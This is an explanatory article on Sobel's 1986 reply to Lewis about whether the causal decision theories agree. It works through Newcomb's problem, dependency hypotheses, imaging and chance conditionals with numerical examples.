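# Sobel's "Old Wine in New Bottles" and Lewis's claim that the causal decision theories agree

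## The decision problem behind the dispute

Causal decision theory is a family of theories on which a rational agent judges an act by what it would bring about, not by what it is merely a sign of. By the end of the 1970s several philosophers had written down versions of the theory, each with its own formula and notation. In *Causal decision theory* (1981), David Lewis reviewed the versions of Allan Gibbard and William Harper, of Brian Skyrms, and of J. Howard Sobel, added one of his own, and argued that all of these theorists "share one common idea, and differ mainly on matters of emphasis and formulation".

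Sobel answered five years later in *Notes on Decision Theory: Old Wine in New Bottles* (1986), published in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* (volume 64, pages 407 to 437), which had also published Lewis's paper. He defended a theory based on a slightly different kind of conditional from Lewis's, but he played down the difference between the two theories in a line that J. Dmitri Gallow quotes in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* (2024). Sobel reprinted his article as chapter 8 of *Taking Chances* (1994), his collected essays on rational choice.

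Sobel (1929–2010) taught at the University of Toronto from 1969 until retiring in 1995, and wrote on decisions, games and ethics. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *In memoriam* (2010), ranked Sobel's version of causal decision theory equally with those of Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and Skyrms, though Rabinowicz was a close friend of Sobel's and had taken part in the argument.

### The terms

A *credence* is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain. *Chance* is objective probability, a feature of the world rather than of anyone's opinion about it. The two can easily differ. In *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory* (1986), Brad Armendt imagines a coin that you know is biased two to one, but you don't know in which direction. The chance of heads is therefore either 2/3 or 1/3. If you think the two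 directions are equally likely, your credence in heads is 1/2, even though you are certain that the chance is not 1/2.

A *partition* is a set of propositions of which exactly one is true, such as "the coin favours heads" and "the coin favours tails". Decision theorists use partitions to evaluate an act by asking how good it would be if each proposition were true, and then taking an average. Not every partition is suitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as fixed when it depends partly on whether she studies. If she had divided the possibilities by something she cannot affect, such as how hard the exam is, she could have found studying worthwhile at each level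 of difficulty.

A *counterfactual* is a conditional of the form "if A were the case, B would be the case", such as "if I were to drop this glass, it would break". An agent deciding what to do needs counterfactuals because she has to consider all the acts she is comparing, though she will perform at most one of them.

That leaves two ways of scoring an act. The *evidential value* of an act A, written V(A), is the average value of the worlds where A is true, weighted by the agent's credences conditional on A. The *causal expected utility* of A, written U(A), is the average value of what A would bring about, and each causal theory defines that average in its own way. If a free ticket pays $10 when a fair coin lands heads, V and U are both $5 for accepting it. In most everyday decisions, as with the ticket, an act is good news just to the extent that it does good, so it took an unusual example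 to show that V and U are different quantities.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone. She knows all of this, and she knows that the predictor is 99% reliable, so her credence that it predicted correctly is 0.99 conditional on either choice.

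| | The million is in the opaque box | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let value equal dollars. The evidential values are then:

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

By this measure the agent should take one box, by a wide margin. The result also holds for less reliable predictors. Armendt does the same calculation for a predictor who is right 90% of the time and gets 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for two. With these prizes the two values are equal at a reliability of 50.05%, so taking one box has the higher value for any predictor more reliable than that.

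But the bottom row of the table has a higher payoff than the top row in both columns. The predictor has already made the prediction, so the million is either in the box or not, and in both cases the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes than she would by taking one. Decision theorists call this *dominance*. Nozick's point was that dominance and the maximising of expected utility conflict here, though each principle had looked beyond dispute.

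Causal decision theorists accept the dominance argument. Lewis describes one-boxing as a policy of managing the news, in which the agent gives up a sure thousand to get more favorable evidence about something she can no longer affect. Others disagree, and Lewis grants that many of them understand the issues very well. Their main argument is that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists usually reply that the set-up rewards irrational people, and that the reward doesn't prove them rational. Lewis and Sobel both favor taking two boxes, so their dispute is not about this question.

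A medical case has the same structure and needs no predictor. In it, smoking does no harm, and the correlation between smoking and cancer comes from a gene that disposes people to both. Armendt gives the pleasure of a cigarette a value of 2 and cancer a value of −1,000, and picks credences that reflect a strong correlation. The evidential value of smoking is then about −738 and that of abstaining about −260. By this measure the agent should abstain, although abstaining cannot rid her of the gene. If we instead hold fixed her credence that she will get cancer, because her choice has no effect on whether she does, smoking comes out ahead by nearly 2, which is the pleasure of the cigarette.

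### From a letter in 1972 to Sobel's reply

Robert Stalnaker had done important work on the logic of conditionals, and on 21 May 1972 he wrote to Lewis with a suggestion about what such conditionals might be good for. Stalnaker's *Letter to David Lewis*, which reached print in 1980, fills barely two pages. His proposal keeps the familiar shape of an expected utility and changes the weights. Where V uses the agent's credence in an outcome conditional on the act, Stalnaker uses her credence in the counterfactual that the outcome would follow if she performed the act. With S₁ to Sₙ as a partition of the possible outcomes, C for credence and ">" for the counterfactual, the formula is:

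u(A) = C(A > S₁) × u(S₁) + … + C(A > Sₙ) × u(Sₙ)

His reason was that an act can be evidence for a state without helping to bring it about. When an act is merely evidence for a desirable state, he wrote, "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" to perform it.

In Newcomb's problem the new weights are easy to find. Consider the counterfactual "if I were to take only the opaque box, I would get the million". Nothing the agent does now alters what is in the box, so this counterfactual is true if the million is already there and false if it is not. Her credence in it is therefore just her credence that the million is there. Call that p. If she were to take both boxes she would get whatever the opaque box holds and the thousand besides:

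U(one box) = 1,000,000p

U(two boxes) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two boxes win by 1,000 whatever p is. The size of p does vary with how the agent expects to choose. If she is almost sure that she will take both boxes, then p is close to 0.01 and the figures are about 10,000 and 11,000. If she is almost sure that she will take one, they are about 990,000 and 991,000. The margin stays the same. (One has to read the counterfactual in the right way. Somebody might say that if she were to take one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and so the million would have been there. Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual, because it revises the past to suit the supposed act, and causal theorists rule it out.)

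Stalnaker pointed out that an agent who has taken both boxes should bet that she has missed the million. This gives her no reason to wish she had chosen otherwise, because another choice would have changed the fair odds on the bet but not the contents of the box. He also saw that one formula could handle mixed cases. Suppose a smoker gives equal credence to two explanations of the link between smoking and cancer, one that a gene causes both and the other that smoking causes cancer. His conditional credence in cancer given smoking does not distinguish the two explanations, but his credence in "if I were to smoke, I would get cancer" does, and only the causal explanation gives him a reason to stop.

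Gibbard and Harper worked the idea out at length in a paper that circulated from 1976 and was published in 1978. They introduced the letters V and U for the two quantities, and they drew the distinction between causal and evidential decision theory in the form that later writers adopted. Their figures for Newcomb's problem are the ones above. Sobel's book manuscript *Probability, Chance and Choice* also dates from 1978. He revised it in 1980 but never published it, which is one reason discussion of his theory tends to start from his 1986 article. In that theory, as Gallow sets it out, to suppose an act is to ask what might then be the case and with what chance. Neither choice has any chance of changing the contents of the box, so the weight on the million is again p.

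Nancy Cartwright, in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979), approached the problem from the philosophy of science. Her insurance company had told her that its policyholders live longer than other people, but that buying a policy would not lengthen her life. She wanted a measure that separates effective strategies from such correlations, and she left utilities out of it. On her account, a strategy is effective for a goal if it raises the probability of the goal when every other factor that causally bears on that goal is held fixed. In Newcomb's problem, that means holding the prediction fixed. One-boxing then does not raise the agent's chance of getting the million, while taking the second box secures the thousand. Cartwright called her formula "structurally identical" to one that Skyrms had proposed for Newcomb's problem. She also thanked Lewis for showing her that her original formula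 was equivalent to the shorter one she printed, so he was already identifying equivalences between causal formulas two years before he claimed that the causal decision theories agree.

Skyrms's book *Causal Necessity* followed in 1980, and Lewis's article in 1981. Both average over a partition of the ways that things outside the agent's influence might be. Lewis calls these ways dependency hypotheses. In Newcomb's problem, the only thing outside the agent's influence that matters is whether the box is full or empty. These possibilities have credences p and 1 − p, and the sums are the same as before.

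All of these theories recommend taking the thousand dollars, so Newcomb's problem cannot distinguish them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the versions make equivalent recommendations when a case meets their background assumptions. The theories differ in those assumptions. Newcomb's problem meets them because there is a fact about what the agent would get from either choice. With a coin that nobody will toss, there may be no fact about which way it would have landed, or even about what its chance of heads would have been. By Gallow's account, the theories of Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper require the first kind of fact, those of Lewis and Skyrms require only the second, and Sobel's requires neither.

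Rabinowicz soon tested Lewis's claim on this point in *Two Causal Decision Theories: Lewis vs Sobel* (1982), published in a volume of essays from Uppsala. As Daniel Listwa reports in *The Faulty Signal Problem* (2018), Rabinowicz showed that a version of Sobel's theory covers some decision problems that Lewis's does not. Rabinowicz and Lewis also corresponded in 1982, and Huw Price printed some of their letters with *The Lion, the 'Which?' and the Wardrobe* (2009). Sobel's own reply appeared in 1986. He continued the comparison with Lewis in a 1989 paper on partition theorems for causal decision theories, which is chapter 9 of *Taking Chances*, next to the reply.

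## How Lewis reduces the theories to one

Lewis's own version of causal decision theory divides the possibilities into *dependency hypotheses*. A dependency hypothesis, K for short, is a maximally specific account of the causal influence that an agent's present acts have, or lack, over everything that matters to her. She doesn't know which K is true, so she takes an average:

U(A) = C(K₁)V(AK₁) + … + C(Kₙ)V(AKₙ)

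The short form is U(A) = Σ C(K)V(AK), where Σ means "add up over every K", AK is the proposition that A and K are both true, and V is ordinary evidential value.

One of Lewis's examples concerns the purring of a cat called Bruce. Gallow quotes him on a hypothesis that gives him full control over whether the purring is loud or soft. To keep things small, suppose that Lewis can either stroke Bruce or leave him alone. There are then four ways in which the purring might depend on what Lewis does. The credences here are invented:

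| | If Lewis strokes Bruce | If Lewis leaves Bruce alone | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| K₁ | loud | loud | 0.2 |
| K₂ | loud | soft | 0.4 |
| K₃ | soft | loud | 0.1 |
| K₄ | soft | soft | 0.3 |

Stroking Bruce may well change how he purrs, but it can't change which row of the table is true, because each row already covers what would happen if Lewis stroked him. A first stroke could also make Bruce more responsive to a second, but a maximally specific hypothesis already includes that effect, since it too depends on the first stroke. The agent has no influence over which K is true, since the K's already describe her influence over everything else.

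An act can still be evidence about which K is true. If Lewis mostly strokes Bruce when Bruce is already in a good mood, then reaching for the cat is a sign of K₁. This is why U and V can differ. Over the same partition, the evidential value of an act is V(A) = Σ C(K | A)V(AK), where C(K | A) is the credence in K conditional on A. Lewis's formula for U is the same except that it uses the unconditional credence C(K).

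V(AK) is undefined if the agent is certain that A and K are not both true, and Lewis admitted that his rule then gives no answer. He thought this should never happen, because a rational agent gives some credence, however small, to every combination of an act and a dependency hypothesis.

### From counterfactuals to dependency hypotheses

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a reprint of their 1978 paper, keep Stalnaker's weights. With O for an outcome, their formula is:

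U(A) = Σ C(A > O)V(O)

The sum now runs over outcomes. (In the form that Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, gives, it runs over states of the world, as Stalnaker's did. If an outcome is just an act together with a state, the two forms are equivalent.)

If loud purring is worth 10 to Lewis, soft purring 2, and the effort of stroking −1, both formulas give the same utilities in the Bruce example. Gibbard and Harper's method uses Lewis's credence that Bruce would purr loudly if stroked. That is true on K₁ and K₂, so the credence is 0.6, and U(stroke) = 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.8. Lewis's own method adds up the rows of the table, which gives 0.2 × 9 + 0.4 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.8. Both methods give 4.4 for leaving Bruce alone.

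The match doesn't depend on the numbers. It holds for any partition of states S when each outcome is the conjunction of an act and a state, and each K is a list of counterfactuals, one for each available act, like a row of the table. The proof takes four steps.

1. Start with Gibbard and Harper's sum for the act A. An outcome that includes some other act could not result from A, so its counterfactual has a credence of 0 and it drops out. The remaining outcomes all have the form AS. "If A, then A and S" is true just when "if A, then S" is true, so the sum is Σ C(A > S)V(AS), taken over the states.
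2. Every K has exactly one entry for A. So A > S is true at just those worlds that belong to a K with A > S as its entry. No two K's are true together, and C(A > S) is therefore the sum of the credences of those K's. For stroking and loud purring this was 0.2 + 0.4.
3. Pick any one of those K's. If K is true and the agent does A, then S is true as well, since a counterfactual is false if its first half is true and its second half false. Every AK-world is therefore an AS-world. But the outcome AS settles everything the agent values, so all AS-worlds are equally good, and V(AK) = V(AS).
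4. Put the credences from step 2 in place of C(A > S), and V(AK) in place of V(AS). Each K appears exactly once, under the state in its entry for A. The sum is now Σ C(K)V(AK), which is Lewis's formula.

Gallow credits this result to Lewis's 1981 article and proves it again in an appendix. The result depends on three assumptions, and the proof shows where each is needed.

Step 1 needs outcomes to be conjunctions of an act and a state. Step 3 needs them to settle everything the agent values, because otherwise an outcome's value could depend on what the act is evidence for. Suppose that in the smoking case the outcomes mention only whether the smoker enjoys her cigarette. V(she smokes and enjoys it) is then an average over worlds weighted by her credence conditional on smoking, and she has cancer in many of those worlds. The bad news about her genes would then affect a formula that Gibbard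 and Harper designed to exclude it. This can't happen if the outcomes also specify whether she gets cancer.

The third assumption is that every act has a definite outcome that would result from it. Gallow calls this counterfactual determinacy. Without it, a K might have no entry for A, and step 2 would fail. Lewis had rejected the assumption in his earlier work on counterfactuals, so he could not simply adopt Gibbard and Harper's theory, though he could prove that it agreed with his whenever the assumption held.

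### A bet that costs $100 and pays $1

Gallow has a quick way to show what goes wrong. Somebody offers to toss a coin and sell you a bet on it for $100. The bet pays $1 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so you would lose either $99 or $100. Which would it be, if you took the bet? Suppose that there is no fact of the matter. "If you took the bet, you would lose $99" is then not true, and neither is "if you took the bet, you would lose $100". If that is so at every possible world, your credence in each of the two is 0, and Gibbard and Harper's formula gives:

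U(bet) = 0 × (−99) + 0 × (−100) = 0

Turning the bet down also scores 0, so the formula permits you to pay $100 for something worth at most a dollar. The weights in an average should add up to 1, but here they add up to 0.

Conditional excluded middle, a principle Stalnaker defended, implies that one of the two counterfactuals must be true. But accepting it does not by itself solve the problem with the bet, because one can say that "either you would lose $99 or you would lose $100" is certainly true while denying that there is any fact about which you would lose. The formula uses your credence in each counterfactual separately, so, as Gallow points out, it needs the stronger assumption that one of them in particular is true.

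To solve this problem, Lewis kept the counterfactuals but weakened their consequents. Even if there is no fact about how the coin would land, it may well be true that if you took the bet, the chance of heads would be 1/2. This is a *chance-consequent conditional*. A dependency hypothesis becomes a list of these conditionals, one for each available act, each giving the chances that all the relevant states would have. Lewis called such a list a probabilistic full pattern.

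To get from these chances to V(AK), you need a rule for turning chances into credences. Lewis had already proposed one, the principal principle. Under this principle, if you know that the chance of heads is 1/2, your credence in heads should be 1/2. The exception is when you have *inadmissible evidence*, which is information about an outcome that doesn't come through its chance, such as a reliable prophecy that the coin will land heads. Without such evidence, you can value the bet at ½ × (−99) + ½ × (−100) = −99.50, and you should turn it down.

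The same method works if you don't know the chance. If you have equal credence in the two possible directions of bias for Armendt's coin, there are two dependency hypotheses. The bet is worth about −99.33 on one and −99.67 on the other, so the average is again −99.50. C(K) accounts for your ignorance of the bias, and V(AK) accounts for the chanciness of the toss.

Lewis still needed a condition like the requirement that outcomes settle everything of value. He required a *rich* partition of states, which means that once the act and the state are described, adding K would tell the agent nothing more that matters to her. The states must also concern events distinct from the act. Given these conditions, Gibbard and Harper's theory is a special case of his. If every chance in every pattern is 0 or 1, and "if A, the chance of S would be 1" means no more than "if A, then S", the patterns become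 the plain lists of the proof above.

### Causal factors in place of counterfactuals

Skyrms's formula contains no counterfactuals at all. He, too, averages over a partition, and each K in it is a maximally specific description of those factors that are outside the agent's influence and causally relevant to the outcomes of her acts. Armendt, who prefers this version to Lewis's, sets it out like this:

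U(A) = Σⱼ C(Kⱼ) Σᵢ C(Oᵢ | AKⱼ)V(OᵢAKⱼ)

The inner sum is V(AKⱼ) written out in full, so the formula has the same form as Lewis's but uses different K's. In the smoking case, the K's are "she has the gene" and "she does not have the gene". With Armendt's figures, smoking is worth about −843 if she has the gene and −153 if she doesn't, and abstaining is worth about −845 and −155. Smoking is therefore better by about 2, whatever her credence that she has the gene.

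Cartwright's measure of an effective strategy belongs here as well. With P for probability, a strategy S is effective for a goal G if:

Σ P(Kⱼ)P(G | SKⱼ) > P(G)

Each Kⱼ is a way the other causal factors for G might be. The equation becomes a decision theory if G has a value of 1, its absence has a value of 0, and P is the agent's credence. The left-hand side is then Skyrms's U(S).

According to Gallow, Skyrms avoided counterfactuals because he thought them ambiguous and wanted as little "unanalyzed counterfactual machinery" as possible. The backtracking reading of Newcomb's problem illustrates the danger of this ambiguity. Skyrms therefore started with chances and influence and used them to define the counterfactuals he needed. On his definition, "if A were the case, the chance of B would be x" is true when A, together with the factors outside the agent's influence, fixes the chance of B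 at x. With counterfactuals defined this way, he accepted both Gibbard and Harper's theory and Lewis's extension of it. He disagreed with Lewis about which notion to take as basic.

Skyrms's K's and Lewis's might divide the worlds slightly differently, so we still need to check that they give the same numbers. Suppose that a coin's bias towards heads might be due to a lead weight or to a brass one. A full description of the causal factors would treat these as two cases, but Lewis would have only one K for them, since the chances after every act are the same. The extra division doesn't change the bet's expected value. The bet is worth −99.33 with either weight, so if your credences in the two are 0.3 and 0.2, they contribute 0.3 × (−99.33) + 0.2 × (−99.33), which equals the 0.5 × (−99.33) from Lewis's single K.

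Gallow proves the general result. Take two partitions, one of which subdivides the other. U is the same on both if each partition meets two conditions:

- each K, together with an act, fixes the chances of everything that might follow
- the agent's credences conditional on the act and K match those chances.

A partition can fail by being too coarse or too fine. In the extreme case of coarseness, it has a single member that is certain to be true. Σ C(K)V(AK) then equals V(A), so the causal theory becomes the evidential one. For a partition that is too fine, suppose that the student with the exam divides the case in which it is hard into "hard, and I pass" and "hard, and I fail". Conditional on the first, her credence in passing is 1, though her chance of passing is far from 1 when she is deciding whether to study. Her partition therefore includes inadmissible evidence, which makes studying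 look like wasted effort again.

The agent has to find a suitable partition. Armendt reports Ellery Eells's objection that this takes a subtler understanding of what is causally relevant, and of what is outside her influence, than a useful theory should require. Armendt replies that one can pick out suitable K's from the agent's own preferences. He adds that she needn't be sure of the causal story. An undecided smoker like Stalnaker's can treat each causal story as a hypothesis, list the factors that would matter if it were true, and use the combinations of story and factors as her K's.

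According to Armendt, Lewis criticized the wording of Skyrms's K's except on a broad reading, which makes them equivalent to Lewis's own dependency hypotheses.

### Two theses, and Sobel's manuscript

Lewis distinguished two claims, one of which could be true even if the other were false. His main thesis is that a rational agent maximizes Σ C(K)V(AK), where the K's are dependency hypotheses. His subsidiary thesis is that the dependency hypotheses are exactly the conjunctions of probabilistic full patterns.

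One can accept the main thesis and reject the subsidiary one. As *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* points out, the dependency hypotheses bring causation into decision theory without committing anyone to a particular analysis of it. Skyrms similarly said that causal decision theorists disagree only when they analyze the K's. Lewis called those differences "small matters compared to our common advocacy" of the formula. That fairly describes what the theorists had in common, but it makes the main thesis a rather undemanding point of agreement. Two people can both endorse the formula and still get different values for U if they disagree about what depends on what. To show that the theories give the same values, Lewis also needed something like the subsidiary thesis.

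He needed it most for the theory in Sobel's manuscript. As Gallow presents it, that theory starts from single worlds. For each world and each act A, there is a set of A-worlds that might result, with weights that add up to 1. To suppose A, the agent moves her credence in each world to those A-worlds in proportion to their weights. This is called *imaging*, and U(A) is the average value of the worlds, weighted by the resulting credences.

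To get from here to Lewis's formula, we sort the worlds into groups, putting two worlds together if, for every available act, the same chances would result at both. These groups are Lewis's dependency hypotheses, if his subsidiary thesis is right. We also assume that Sobel's weights are these same chances. Supposing A then moves credence only within a group, because the chances that would follow A at a K-world are all chances of worlds where K is still true. Each group therefore keeps its total credence, C(K). Credence from every world in the group goes to the same AK-worlds in the same proportions. If the agent has no inadmissible evidence, those proportions are also her credences conditional on AK, so the average value within the group is V(AK). Adding up the groups gives Σ C(K)V(AK). Under these assumptions, imaging and conditionalizing lead to the same sum, though they are different operations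 and Listwa thinks that the difference matters a great deal for how we understand deliberation.

The weak point is the assumption that every world has a probabilistic full pattern. Lewis was confident that the conjunction of any such pattern is a dependency hypothesis, but he assumed the converse, that every dependency hypothesis comes from such a pattern, "not without misgivings". He noted that this meant accepting a special case of conditional excluded middle, the principle at issue in the coin bet. Gallow thinks Lewis was worried that there might be no fact even about what the chances would be.

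Lewis put the subsidiary thesis forward much more tentatively than the main one. If some worlds turned out to lack a full pattern, he said, his approach and Sobel's would differ and one might have to choose between them, "but let us cross that bridge if we come to it". His main thesis could still hold in that case if someone found another way to define a dependency hypothesis.

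## Sobel's own theory and the differences he finds

Sobel's theory does not need a full pattern at every world. It starts from a special conditional that he called "causal" or "practical", whose definition Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory* (2021), sets out in two clauses. "If A, then B" is true in this sense just when one of the following holds:

- B is the case, and would still be the case if A were the case.
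- B is not the case, but if A were the case, B would come about as a causal consequence.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the million is already in the opaque box. Then "if I took one box, the million would be there" is true by the first clause, because the million is there and would stay there. If the box is empty, the conditional is false, since taking one box would not put the million in it. The definition therefore rules out the backtracking reading.

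The first clause also stops an act from getting credit for something that would happen anyway. Gallow discusses a case of Brian Hedden's in which you want a window broken, and someone has just thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw a rock too, it will deflect the first one and break the window, so the breaking will be an effect of your throw. But the window breaks whether or not you throw, so the breaking adds the same amount to both options. The only difference left is the effort of throwing, which makes not throwing the better option.

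Write A ⇒ w for the practical conditional whose consequent is a whole world w. In its simplest form, Sobel's formula is:

U(A) = Σ C(A ⇒ w)V(w)

Using worlds satisfies one of the conditions in Lewis's proof, that outcomes include everything the agent values, because a world can't leave any of it out.

### Imaging

The simple formula works only if each act would lead to one particular world. For cases such as coin tosses, Sobel used a more general form, the *chance conditional*. Gallow quotes it from page 418 of the 1986 article: if it were the case that A, it might be the case that C, "might with a chance of x". This amounts to the ordinary counterfactual "if A, then C" when x is 1, and to "if A, then not C" when x is 0.

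To get from these conditionals to a utility, let wᴬ(X) be the value of x at the world w, when X is the consequent. We can think of it as the share of w's credence that imaging moves to X-worlds when the agent supposes A. The agent's credence in X on the supposition that A is then:

Cᴬ(X) = Σ C(w)wᴬ(X)

and the utility of A is:

U(A) = Σ Cᴬ(w)V(w)

One can do the same sum in two stages. For each world, one first averages the values of the worlds that A might lead to from there, using the shares as weights. One then averages the results over all the worlds, using the agent's credences as weights. Rabinowicz describes the utility of an act this way in *Letters from Long Ago* (2009), with chances as the weights in the first stage.

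Newcomb's problem shows how imaging differs from conditionalizing. Suppose that the agent is equally likely to take one box or two, and that the predictor is 99% reliable. There are four kinds of world:

| World | Credence | Credence conditional on one-boxing | Credence imaged on one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Two boxes, full | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
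| Two boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Conditionalizing deletes the two-boxing worlds and scales up the rest. Imaging instead moves the credence in those worlds to one-boxing worlds. Her choice doesn't affect what is in the box, so the 0.495 in the last row goes to the world where she takes one box and finds it empty, and the 0.005 in the third row goes to the world where she takes one box and finds the million. On the supposition that she takes one box, her credence in the million is therefore still 0.5. Taking one box is worth 500,000, and taking both is worth 501,000.

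Lewis and Skyrms get the same answer as Sobel but account for causation differently. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, they build causation into the states of the world, so they can use ordinary probabilities. Sobel builds it into the probabilities instead, which lets him use any worlds he likes as states.

### What separates Sobel from his rivals

Gibbard and Harper's theory is the special case of Sobel's in which every share is 0 or 1, provided that their outcomes settle everything of value. Sobel's theory can also handle the coin-toss bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if you win. From any world, half of the credence goes to worlds where you lose $99 and half to worlds where you lose $100. The bet is therefore worth −$99.50, and the calculation doesn't require a fact about how the coin would have landed.

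Lewis also gets −$99.50, but he uses a chance-consequent conditional (if you took the bet, the chance of heads *would be* ½). In Sobel's version, if you took the bet, it *might*, with a chance of ½, be heads. On page 419, in a passage that Gallow quotes, Sobel wrote that the differences between the two kinds of conditional, "and between Lewis' theory and mine, are not...great". (The ellipsis is Gallow's, so Sobel may have qualified this more than the quotation suggests.) Armendt, writing in the same year, counted Sobel's theory among four versions that are very much alike in spirit, but he thought the differences between them philosophically significant.

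An invented example shows where the word order matters. An agent can pay to play a game in which she draws a ball from an urn and wins $10 if it is red. If she played, she would be drawing from one of two urns. The chance of red is 0.2 with the first urn and 0.8 with the second. Nothing about the world settles which urn it would be, and nothing gives either urn a chance of being the one. (This last stipulation is essential. If a fair coin would pick the urn after she paid, the chance of red would be 0.5 and Lewis would have all he needs.)

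No conditional of the form "if she played, the chance of red would be x" is true. The chance would not be 0.2, because she might be drawing from the second urn, or 0.8, because she might be drawing from the first, and neither urn gives red any other chance. If she is sure of all this, she gives no credence to any of Lewis's full patterns, and if his dependency hypotheses are just those patterns, his formula has nothing to average. This is the same problem that he found in Gibbard and Harper's theory, with chances in place of outcomes.

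Sobel's form can still give a number. If the two urns get equal weight, each world's credence is split equally between worlds with the first urn and worlds with the second. The share for red is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.5. If she played, it might, with a chance of 0.5, be red, so the game is worth $5 before subtracting what she pays to play.

Skyrms's theory differs from Sobel's at the same point, because each of Skyrms's K's, together with an act, has to fix the chances of the possible outcomes, and nothing fixes them in the urn game. Cartwright's measure also differs from Sobel's theory here if we read her probabilities as chances, since it needs a probability of red for each way the other causal factors might be.

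Gallow reports a less artificial, more familiar example than the urn game. It comes from James Joyce, whose 1999 book on causal decision theory also uses imaging. Suppose you had one more child than you will in fact have. Joyce thinks the question of what chance she would have of becoming a dentist has no answer, because the facts don't make any particular chance reasonable. Hedden has a more general worry about Lewis's middle position. He thinks that if we doubt that there is a fact about what would happen, we should also doubt that there is always a fact about the precise chance that something would happen.

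### Where the weights come from

Sobel's advantage in the urn game depends on giving the two urns equal weight, and so far nothing supports that assumption. The weights can't be the chances of the two urns, because there are no such chances. But they affect what the agent should do. Suppose it costs $4 to play. With equal weights, the game is worth $5, so she should pay. If the first urn has weight 0.9 and the second 0.1, the share for red is only 0.26 and the game is worth $2.60, so she should refuse.

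According to Gallow, Sobel and Joyce both thought that the shares are in many cases simply the chances that things would have, but both had reservations about saying so in general. When there is no fact about those chances, Joyce only sets bounds on Cᴬ(X). The lower bound is the agent's expectation of the chance that X would have if she did A. The upper bound is 1 minus her expectation of the chance that X would fail to occur if she did A. If she thinks there may be no such chance, that possibility adds nothing to either expectation.

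Suppose, for example, that she has a credence of 0.6 that a fair coin would pick the urn, which would make the chance of red 0.5, and a credence of 0.4 that nothing would settle which urn is picked. The lower bound is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the upper bound is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The gap between them is 0.4. It always equals her credence that there is no fact about the chance, so if she is certain that there is none, the bounds are 0 and 1.

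That seems too permissive. Joyce's bounds would then allow her to give red a weight of 0.05, although its chance is at least 0.2 with either urn. Gallow suggests a more definite method that satisfies the bounds. It starts with the strongest proposition that would be true if she played, which here includes her drawing from one urn or the other. It then averages the chances of red at the worlds where that proposition is true, weighting each world by her credence in it conditional on the proposition. The result must be between 0.2 and 0.8, and it is 0.5 if she considers the two urns equally likely.

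The recipe makes the weights depend partly on the agent's evidence, so two people could assign different weights at the same world without either being wrong about any chance. That makes it hard to see why Sobel's x should count as a chance at all. Treating the weights instead as basic facts about what might have happened would keep them objective, but the agent would have little idea how to find them out. Lewis's theory avoids this problem only because it gives no answer in the cases where the problem arises.

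### Whether the causal clause does any work

Schwarz raises a different problem with the practical conditional itself. He asks what the words "as a causal consequence" in the second clause add to an ordinary counterfactual. He leaves chance aside, so each act would lead from any given world to just one world.

The clause might seem to help with a case of Cian Dorr's. Frank has spent his life defending a deterministic system of laws, which is in fact true. He would like to give $1,000 to charity but is fairly sure he won't. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, if Frank had acted differently, the past would have been the same and a small breach of the actual laws would have occurred. So if Frank gave the money, the system would be false and he would have devoted his life to a mistake. Combined with this account, Gibbard and Harper's formula implies that he should keep the money, which is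 absurd. A formula that counts only causal consequences avoids this result, because giving to charity would not *cause* his life's work to be mistaken.

Schwarz shows that the restricted formula still fails in a similar case. Frank now has to affirm or deny the system, and a listener, Tim, will believe whatever he says. Frank knows that the system is true, and he wants Tim to have a true belief. On Lewis's account, if Frank denied the system, it would be false, so Tim's belief that it was false would be true. Frank's denial would cause Tim to have this true belief, so even the restricted formula recommends the denial. The restriction also creates a new problem. If Frank values speaking the truth for its own sake, the formula leaves this out, because his utterance doesn't cause itself to be true.

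These objections are to a version that sums over outcomes, and Sobel summed over worlds. Could a whole world be a causal consequence of an act? A world includes everything that happened before the act, and the act didn't cause any of that. If the answer is no, the second clause never applies to worlds. A ⇒ w is then true only if w is the actual world and the agent does A in it, and Sobel's formula shrinks to:

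U(A) = Σ C(A and w)V(w)

Suppose an agent can take either $0.50 or $1.00, and her credence that she will take the dollar is 0.1. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45 for the fifty cents and 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.10 for the dollar. (Schwarz's post prints 0.4 for the first figure.) So it recommends the smaller sum only because she expects to take it. If she had to lose one of these amounts instead, the figures would be −0.45 and −0.10, and the formula would recommend losing the dollar.

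Schwarz thinks this is too crazy to be what Sobel meant. Sobel must have thought that whole worlds are often consequences of ordinary acts. But the problem remains even if they often are. If the practical conditional and the ordinary counterfactual agree about every world, the causal clause is redundant, and Sobel's theory without chances is the theory of Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper. If they disagree at some world to which the agent gives credence, that world's credence is left out of the sum. The weights then add up to less than 1, which pulls the utility of the act towards 0. For an agent who cares only about doing A, and values every A-world at 1, doing A would have a utility below 1.

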